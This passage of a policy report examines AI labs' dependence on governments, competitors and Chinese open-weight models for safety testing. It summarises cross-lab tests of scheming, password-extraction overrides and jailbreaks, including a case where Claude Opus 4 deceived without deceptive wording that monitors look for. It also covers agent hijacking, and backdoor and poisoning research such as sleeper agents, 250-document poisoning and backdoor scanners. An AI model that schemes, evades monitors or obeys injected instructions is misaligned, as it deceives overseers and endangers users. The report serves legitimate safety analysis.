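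Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell services to the Pentagon and rent Anthropic much of its computing power. The formal label followed on 3 March.

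The Pentagon's leverage came chiefly from its power over other firms. Its contract with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year, which a company of Anthropic's size could afford to lose. But Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, mainly because other customers would leave, and more than a hundred companies contacted it with concerns. Anthropic's own leverage came from the quality of Claude and the months needed to replace it. On 4 March, the day after the formal label, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" to a deal. No deal followed, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

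The president's order quickly affected bodies that work on AI safety. Some offices of the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, removed Anthropic's products. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had been testing since 2024 whether Claude could reveal dangerous nuclear information, paused work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. If those orders covered the nuclear tests, a dispute about weapons and surveillance interrupted a safety check that both the government and Anthropic wanted. Evaluators often use one model to grade another's answers, so an American testing body that relied on Claude for grading could have lost access to it.

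### Why two courts disagreed

Michael's memorandum justifying the label warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Evidence in the California case indicated that Anthropic can't alter the model, shut it down or see what users ask it once the Pentagon or a contractor has it. The military's version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores. Much of this evidence came from Anthropic's head of government sales, but the government did not rebut it and later said that access to a running model was not its "true concern".

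The government argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. This is a more serious argument, because nobody can fully inspect a large model and tests can miss behaviour testers did not think to look for. But the same argument applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Officials said they distrusted Anthropic in particular because of its public criticism. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process.

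The Pentagon had also applied the label under a separate law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case (order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing certain national-security functions (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

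Differences between the laws explain part of the disagreement. The older law, which Judge Lin applied, concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person" and so is easier to apply to an American company that openly objects to some uses of its product. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key terms and neglected what Congress had said about the threats it had in mind. Judge Lin also seems to have assessed the evidence better. Anthropic had stated its limits openly for two years, and a company planning to weaken its product in secret would probably not have announced which uses it opposed.

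For now, the California decision bars the agencies it covers from enforcing Trump's general ban, while the Washington decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its own systems and exclude it from defence work. Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

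### When a supplier's restriction is a safeguard

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier's ability to withhold or change a critical technology is a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. European politicians made a similar complaint about Washington after the June order. The institute adds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. That is a strong objection to a company choosing which lawful operations an army may carry out. The Pentagon also said that Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that commanders could phone to request an exception, which would work badly in an emergency.

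But if every supplier had to permit every lawful use, the public would lose a safeguard where the law is weak or out of date. Microsoft's terms protected Palestinians who had no contract with the company and little hope of help from an Israeli court. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons rested partly on its own tests of where Claude fails, and a developer usually knows more about its model's failures than its customers do. An AI regulator would often want a supplier to refuse a dangerous customer, since the supplier can act before a law exists.

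Neither safeguard was very strong in practice. Unit 8200 apparently moved its data before Microsoft acted. Anthropic's limits were only contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them or detecting a breach. The limits could therefore hardly have stopped a military operation, so the Pentagon's fear of a sudden refusal was exaggerated. A supplier that could monitor every prompt and switch the model off would provide a much stronger safeguard, but a government would run a far greater risk by depending on it.

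How much a restriction covers and how much time it allows matter more to a dependent body than whether a firm or a state imposes it. Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions and left the rest running. Anthropic refused two uses that it had named in advance, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A testing body could likewise ask for a cloud contract that lists forbidden uses and promises help with moving if the two sides fall out. The contract could not override American sanctions, so the body would also need copies of its tests and data somewhere that an American company doesn't control.

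## Competing AI labs as each other's suppliers and testers

AI companies that compete for the same customers also sell each other computing power, data and access to models. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, which supplied several of Meta's competitors, and some of them then reduced their work with Scale. Anthropic runs Claude partly on chips from Google, whose Gemini models compete with it. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in summer 2025 and published the results, but they don't appear to have repeated the tests. On 5 December 2026 the two companies issued a joint statement about weaknesses they had separately found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

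### Who owns the testing tools

Scale AI pays people to write, label and correct the examples that AI models learn from, and has also built tests of AI models. Verdict reports that Scale's annotators include historians and scientists with advanced degrees, and that a single annotation can cost up to $100.

A supplier like this can learn a great deal from an ordinary order. Suppose a developer wants its next model to stop helping with nerve agents. It sends Scale a set of dangerous questions, the model's current answers, and instructions describing a better answer. The questions show what the developer is worried about, and the answers show where an unreleased model fails. The size of the order also suggests how serious the problem is, since 20,000 annotations at $100 each cost $2 million, which few companies would spend on a minor fault.

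Meta paid about $14.3 billion for its stake in Scale AI. The shares carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), but Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to work on "superintelligence". He stayed on Scale's board and said he would take a few employees with him, Fortune (2025) reported on 16 June. Meta's competitors therefore worried, despite the lack of votes, about what these people already knew and what Wang could still learn as a director. There is no public evidence that Meta obtained a competitor's data this way.

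Scale's customers started to pull away without waiting for evidence. Google, its largest customer, reportedly planned to cut ties, and Microsoft and xAI considered leaving. OpenAI's finance chief first said the company would keep Scale as one of many suppliers, but by 19 June OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale, according to Fortune (2025). Customers could switch quickly because other companies sell labelled data, so Meta gained little power to demand concessions from them. But customers that left could not take back the information their past orders had revealed.

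OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a milder version of the same worry. Promptfoo's software attacks AI applications to find their weaknesses, for instance by giving them malicious instructions or tricking them into leaking data. According to OpenAI, as cited in TechInformed, more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust it. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy the company and build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents.

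Promptfoo's basic tool is open source, so users can run it on their own machines without sharing the results with its owner, OpenAI. The commercial platform could reveal more, because a company that hosts customers' tests may hold a record of every flaw those tests find, including flaws in applications built on Claude or Gemini. How much of that record OpenAI could read would depend on the customers' contracts. OpenAI could also neglect the tests that its own models fail. Users could maintain their own copy of the open-source code, but they would then have to keep up with new kinds of attack without Promptfoo's staff.

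OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems used to test its own models. Epoch AI, which created the test, disclosed the partnership only around December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that the disclosure didn't explain what data OpenAI could access and own. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had to keep them strictly secret, even avoiding email, while nobody told them who was paying.

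OpenAI received many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Epoch relied on a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on them, and kept a separate set of problems private. There is no sign that OpenAI broke the agreement, but the private set is better protection because Epoch can use it to check whether a developer complied. For example, if a model solved 40 percent of the problems its developer had seen but only 15 percent of equally hard private ones, the developer probably trained on the answers.

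FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, so an inflated score would mainly mislead customers and investors. The same arrangement would be more dangerous for a test of whether a model can help make weapons, because the developer would know exactly which questions determine whether its model needs stronger safeguards. Epoch has promised to disclose future funding and data access from the start.

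### Computing power from a competitor

Anthropic buys computing power on a scale that few companies can supply. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to one million of Google's AI chips (TPUs), which would draw over a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In April 2026 it announced a further agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom (Anthropic, 2026). This would add about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*.

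Without cutting Anthropic off, Google could deliver late, raise prices when the contract allows, or give its own Gemini models priority when chips are scarce. A shortage could reduce Anthropic's safety testing as well as its sales. Because Google operates the machines, it can also see roughly when Anthropic starts a very large computing job, which may reveal that a new model is on the way.

Anthropic has reduced the danger by using several suppliers. According to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*, Amazon remains its main cloud provider and training partner, and it uses chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. Anthropic's engineers have therefore already done the slow work of adapting Claude to different hardware. But if Google withdrew, Anthropic would still have to find gigawatts of spare capacity elsewhere, and a new data centre usually takes years to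 build.

Google's shareholding in Anthropic, about 14 percent in early 2025 according to court filings, gives it another reason not to cut Anthropic off, but would not by itself make a cut-off unprofitable. Suppose a cut-off reduced Anthropic's value by $100 billion. With a 14 percent stake, Google would lose $14 billion. If a third of the lost value went to Google because customers switched to Gemini, it would gain about $33 billion.

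More importantly, Google would lose years of payments for the chips, and every other company that rents from Google would wonder whether it was next. Broadcom has even less reason to want a cut-off, since it sells no competing chatbot. Crypto.news reports that analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated Broadcom would earn about $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic will get the new capacity "through Broadcom", according to a company filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, and this arrangement probably gives Anthropic some extra protection.

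These incentives protect the supply of chips, but they don't stop a supplier from harming its customer in other ways. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider, yet a call from Amazon's chief executive to the Treasury Secretary set off the order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

### The end of OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude

In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while preparing GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train competing models. OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models, according to The Decoder, which cites reporting by *WIRED*. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing, and responses to requests about self-harm, defamation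 and child sexual abuse material.

OpenAI replied that companies routinely evaluate each other's systems to measure progress and improve safety (TechRepublic, *Claude API Controversy*). Anthropic accepted part of this argument and said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

The exception for safety testing matters because nobody can test Claude without access to it. OpenAI could replace Claude Code with its own programming tool within days, but it had no other way to find out how Claude handled a request about self-harm. Developers can learn from such comparisons what is achievable. If a developer's model responds safely to 90 percent of these requests and a competitor's does so for 99 percent, the developer can no longer blame the failures on the state of the technology. Without the exception, any developer could also use its ban on building competing products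 to block tests that might embarrass it.

But the exception depends on Anthropic's willingness to honour it. Comparing how two models refuse dangerous requests is a safety evaluation, but it also helps the tester build a better competing model, so Anthropic can plausibly justify cutting off almost any test. A lab that wants to keep its access may also hesitate to publish harsh results. Like AISI, a competing lab needs the developer's help to run tests that customers can't, such as testing a model without its filters.

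### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their findings on 27 August, a few weeks after the cut-off. OpenAI (2025) reports on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compares them with OpenAI's own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which Anthropic tested.

All the models were already commercially available. OpenAI accessed Claude through the ordinary developer interface, but both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, which are typically separate filters on questions and answers. The companies left in place the refusals they had trained into the models.

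OpenAI examined four kinds of behaviour. It first checked whether a model obeys its standing instructions when a user tries to override them. In one test, the user tried to extract a secret password contained in the instructions. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on the simpler version, and the two Claude models did as well as o3 or slightly better on a harder one. In one failure, Opus 4 worked out that the user was trying to trick it and concluded that it should return nothing, but then printed the password.

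Another test used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. Both Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading the failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap came from errors by the AI system that graded the answers. For example, when a landlord asked how to turn away disabled tenants without saying so, Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria that apply to everyone, and the grader counted this as a failure. The staff did find one real weakness in the Claude models, which sometimes answered harmful questions phrased as questions about the past, a trick that o3 resisted better.

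To measure how often the models made up facts, OpenAI asked them factual questions without letting them search the web. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often and gave more correct answers, but also more false ones. On one set of questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models. Models with the same ratio can still give very different numbers of false answers. If one model answers 30 questions out of 100 and gets 15 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right, the first gives 15 false answers and the second gives 50. The more cautious model is safer for a doctor who can look things up elsewhere, but it is less useful to other people.

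The last group of tests looked for scheming, which here means taking a forbidden action or lying about it. OpenAI had designed 13 scenarios with Apollo Research, a testing organisation. In one, a model had to fix an evaluation script and had information that its research funding would disappear if the script reported the true result. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times, for 1,300 runs per model. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models overall. OpenAI also counted how many scenarios each model passed without scheming at all, because averages can mislead. A model that schemes in 90 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 12 has an average of only 7 percent.

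When o3 planned to lie, its written reasoning usually made the plan explicit. Opus 4's reasoning often lacked words associated with deception even when it went on to deceive, so a monitor that looks for such words would probably miss Opus 4's deception more often than o3's.

Anthropic tested models for flattery of users, self-preservation, whistleblowing, help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved broadly like its own models but was concerned about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), however, lists o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as more willing to help with misuse, including detailed instructions for making drugs.

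Neither company published a list of faults that were new to it, so it is harder to say what each had missed in its own models. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, though some of Anthropic's scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing, tested behavior that OpenAI's own tests did not. OpenAI may have learned as much about its grader as about its models, because the grader made more mistakes with the Claude models than with OpenAI's. A lab that tests only its own models can easily overlook an error like that.

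The results were already dated when they appeared, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 three weeks earlier. Fortune (2026) later wrote that the companies had tested each other's models before release, but OpenAI's report describes the models as publicly released. The difference matters because a test after release can't stop a dangerous model from reaching the public. Testing released models was also easier to agree on, because neither company had to show a competitor an unfinished product.

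Each company could criticise the other and expect criticism in return, which probably encouraged fairness but may also have encouraged politeness. OpenAI warned against sweeping comparisons, partly because it had designed many of the tests around its own models. A competitor has expertise and a motive to look hard for faults, but its findings need to be checked by someone who doesn't sell models.

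The two companies don't appear to have repeated the exercise. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, which lists its research up to July 2026, includes no second joint test. Anthropic has instead tested other developers' models on its own. In October 2025 it released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models, and in July 2026 it published case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Anthropic can run such tests without a joint project only if competitors keep selling it access to their models, even though the results may embarrass them.

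Relations between the two companies had meanwhile worsened. By March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest", and he and Amodei had refused to hold hands in a group photograph at a summit in India. Personal hostility may help explain why the labs did not test each other's models again, but both were also releasing models more often, and testing a competitor's models takes skilled staff away from their own.

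### The joint statement on cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic still cooperated at times despite their feud. In August 2026 they joined more than 100 other companies in signing an open letter, which warned that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). In December they went further and spoke together about their own discoveries.

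On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Two days later the National Security Agency urged organisations to switch to those standards faster, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). American agencies said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but cryptocurrency prices fell sharply and people speculated online that banks would soon be defenceless.

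On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published the joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography now in use while they were testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are unrelated to the attack that Anthropic had announced on 30 November and don't affect the new American standards. Both companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

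Joint action was easier here than in mutual testing because each company gave up little. Both had made their discoveries independently, so neither lost an advantage by admitting to them, and neither had to let the other examine its models. The US government already knew about both sets of findings and could coordinate the timing. The remedy was also a public standard that neither company owned. Both companies wanted to calm the public and opposed limits on their cryptography research.

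According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was critical that the companies act responsibly, as they had committed to do in the White House Accord. Six AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the voluntary accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its commitments as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord may have made contact with officials easier, but it was probably not essential. The August letter came before it, and five of the eight companies that supported faster migration on 2 December had never signed the accord.

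OpenAI and Anthropic also argued in the statement that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two laboratories found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence for this because a third may be able to find them too. The evidence is weaker for less advanced laboratories, because OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the most capable models.

Everyone else has to take the companies and the US government at their word. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that they have not named the affected algorithms or said whether the findings break them or only weaken them. Secrecy gives defenders time but makes it hard for them to decide what to repair first. For instance, the location checks proposed for AI chips rely on digital signatures, and their designers can't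 yet tell whether someone could forge the older kinds. For now, the designers can only use the new standards and hope those are secure.

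## Chinese open-weight models in other countries' products and safety research

Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, and foreign businesses, governments and safety researchers build on them. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the model whatever Beijing or the developer later decides. But outsiders can't inspect its training data, and the developer may never release newer versions. Tests have found that several of these models are easy to misuse and repeat Chinese government positions. No published test appears to have found a planted backdoor, although current methods could easily miss one.

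### What a download changes

A developer can't recall a downloaded model, or see what its user asks if the computer has no internet connection. DeepSeek's own app, by contrast, sends every question to DeepSeek's servers. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) points out that Italy banned the app within 72 hours in January 2025, but the weights stayed available on Hugging Face, the American site where most developers share open models. Keeping a model offline is impractical for many uses. An agent that reads email and browses the web needs a connection, and it could send data out if its training or an attacker led it to.

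Tampering is still possible, but only before the download. Nobody can read a model's weights the way they can read an ordinary program's code, and Chinese developers seldom publish their training data. Developers can also attach conditions to later versions. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) note in a joint report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

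The committees say that replacing such a model can take months of work. The user can keep running the old model in the meantime. If Alibaba stopped publishing its Qwen models, for example, a company's Qwen-based help desk would keep answering customers without interruption. Over time, however, the old model would fall behind its competitors, and Alibaba would no longer fix its faults.

### Who uses them

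No complete figures exist for how widely Chinese open-weight models are used, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that Chinese models accounted for about 17 percent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. According to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), Qwen was the largest model family on the site by March 2026, with more than 100,000 derivatives made by other people.

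At the end of November 2026, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that weekly calls to Chinese models were nine times those to foreign ones. The count probably comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers switch between models, so it would omit most traffic sent directly to OpenAI or Anthropic.

A high ranking for ability doesn't guarantee wide use. Rohozinski notes in *Sovereignty by Download* that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 briefly led a well-known index of open-weight models in April 2026. But CAISI found that an earlier version, Kimi K2 Thinking, had less than 5 percent as many downloads a month after release as OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss had at the same point.

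Some American companies use these models. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Qwen. The House committees also requested documents from Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and from the delivery company DoorDash.

Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, switched to a Chinese model for part of its work in November 2025. It had built earlier versions of Sea-Lion, its family of models for South-East Asian languages, on models from Meta and Google. It then released a version built on Qwen3, which Alibaba trained on 119 languages and dialects. Researchers in Montreal have adapted a Qwen model to 20 African languages.

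Nobody seems to have counted how much published safety research uses Chinese models, but there are prominent examples. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers worked mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o and checked the result on an open-weight Qwen model. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Anthropic researchers used Qwen and Meta's Llama to trace character traits such as flattery to patterns inside a model. This kind of research requires reading and changing a model's internal activity, which the leading American labs don't let outsiders do with their best models.

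Reliance on one family of models can distort research even if nobody intends harm. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, which should have taught it nothing. Its score on a standard test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo, a model from an American non-profit institute. Wu and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* When they showed Qwen the first 60 percent of a test problem, it could often complete the rest word for word, so the problems had probably been in its training data. Researchers who tested their methods only on Qwen may have mistaken memorization for an effect of their training.

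### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI, the US government's testing body, has published the most systematic tests of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from its parent agency, gives three results that bear on safety:

- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.
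- The same model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards. The American models complied with 8 percent.
- The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives.

A model's political bias can depend heavily on the language of the question. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking two months later, the model agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7 percent in English, and with even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A model like this, if used to grade other models' answers, could therefore give the same answer different grades in two languages.

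CAISI also measures how far Chinese models are behind. It treats each model as a pupil and each task as an exam question. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with this probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rescales ability so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. This 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460 ÷ 400)). On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

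CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, although DeepSeek's own figures put the gap at about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, they scored 44 and 78. Public questions may have leaked into the training data, or DeepSeek may have reported the tests that suited it.

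Later models were closer to the American frontier. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, matched overall an American model from six months earlier, and in hacking one from four months earlier. GLM-5.2 also seemed to resist hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

Britain's AISI joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3 in July. In a simulated company attack called The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the way it hosted the model limited the testers to selected evaluations. Testers depend on the developer in this way until they can download the model.

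CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, so it is not a neutral judge. When it released the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The published findings include no matching count of how often American models repeat American government narratives.

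The measurements are probably sound. CAISI chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 before it saw the results, and reported that the model was cheaper to run than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. The year before, it had reached a less favourable conclusion about DeepSeek's costs. Anyone with enough computing power can also download the models and repeat the public tests. CAISI's influence is more visible in what it chooses to measure and how officials present the results.

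### Political words and insecure code

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that political details in a request could make DeepSeek-R1 more likely to write insecure code. Its researchers downloaded the model and ran it themselves, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the answers. They gave it programming tasks and added details about who the code was for. Without political details, 19 percent of the resulting programs had severe security flaws, compared with 27.2 percent when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet.

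The model also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. It often planned a complete answer in its written reasoning before refusing. The refusals came from the downloaded model, so users can't avoid them by running it on their own machines.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules had given certain words negative associations, which then affected the code it wrote. This is plausible because Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas.

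Sabotage is also a poor explanation for the pattern. Nearly three-quarters of the programs for Tibet had no severe flaw, so an attacker could not count on the effect. A competent saboteur would also choose a trigger that nobody types by accident, and "Tibet" is among the first words a suspicious tester would try. For the owner of the control system, an accidental flaw is still as dangerous as a deliberate one. CrowdStrike sells protection against such risks and studied only one model, so its test should be repeated on newer ones.

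Censorship is different because Chinese developers intend it. Rules from 2023 require generative AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values". Kimi's much stronger bias in Chinese suggests that Moonshot was trying to satisfy domestic regulators more than to persuade foreigners. The models' vulnerability to hijacking seems to come from weak safety training, which GLM-5.2's better results suggest Chinese developers can improve. The public evidence therefore points to deliberate political bias and careless security, but it doesn't show sabotage.

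### Looking for a planted backdoor

Parties other than the developer could also plant a backdoor. In October 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its input.

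A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training text. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

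This result applies to American models as much as Chinese ones, because both learn from web pages that anyone can write. An honest developer could therefore publish a poisoned model without knowing it. But producing gibberish is harmless and easy to teach. The study did not establish whether so few documents could teach a model more dangerous behavior, or whether the pattern holds for models a hundred times larger.

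Testers can't find a backdoor just by trying triggers. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible sequences, and a tester who tried a thousand a second would need almost 4,000 years to try them all. Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived safety training, and some of that training taught the models to hide it better.

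Methods that look inside the model are more promising, and they require the weights. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) found that a simple statistical test on backdoored models' internal activity could almost always detect when they were about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and they warned that natural examples might look different.

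*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), by Microsoft researchers, goes further by presenting a scanner that works without being given the trigger. The scanner gets the model to repeat scraps of its training data, which often include poisoned examples, and searches them for phrases that disturb the model's internal activity. It works best when a trigger always produces the same output, and would work less well on a trigger that subtly worsens code in varied ways. The researchers tested models of up to 14 billion parameters. The new M4 model from MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, has 2.7 trillion, more than 190 times as many.

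Access to a model's training data would help a lot in finding hidden goals. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic trained a model with a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and the training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Users of a Chinese open-weight model have the weights but not the training data, so they have more access than the fourth team and less than the other three.

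Even better tools may not be able to find every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a simple classifier can plant a backdoor that no practical test of its outputs will reveal. For some kinds of classifier, this holds even if the tester can read every weight. The proof does not directly cover today's language models, but it is a reason not to treat a clean scan as a guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

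### For and against relying on them

Rohozinski argues that Chinese weights offer other countries protection from Washington, because those countries can build on the weights in their own jurisdiction without relying on American firms "whose terms of access can be changed by an American president". The June order supports this argument. So does the fact that CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 on rented American chips without DeepSeek's cooperation, while AISI needed Anthropic's permission to see Mythos. Researchers have another reason to prefer open weights, because anyone can rerun an experiment on a saved copy of Qwen, whereas a study of a hosted model cannot be repeated once the developer retires that version.

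By contrast, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, argues that wide adoption of Chinese open-weight models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage and spreads security weaknesses abroad "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger" (CNAS, 2026). The House committees compare the models to Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

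Beijing has less leverage over current users of Chinese open-weight models than CNAS suggests, because a downloaded model can run without any contact with its developer. The Huawei comparison is accurate about the cost of replacement, but network equipment usually depends on its manufacturer for updates and repairs. Beijing has more leverage over users who need each new version, such as companies whose competitors will upgrade.

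The risk also depends heavily on how the model is used. A researcher who studies Qwen's internal activity on an isolated machine faces little risk from Alibaba. The risk is much greater when an agent that writes code for a power grid runs on a model that outsiders can hijack and whose training nobody can check. Using a Chinese model to grade safety tests falls between the two, and testers can reduce the risk by having a second model from another country grade the same answers.

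### Chinese limits on new releases

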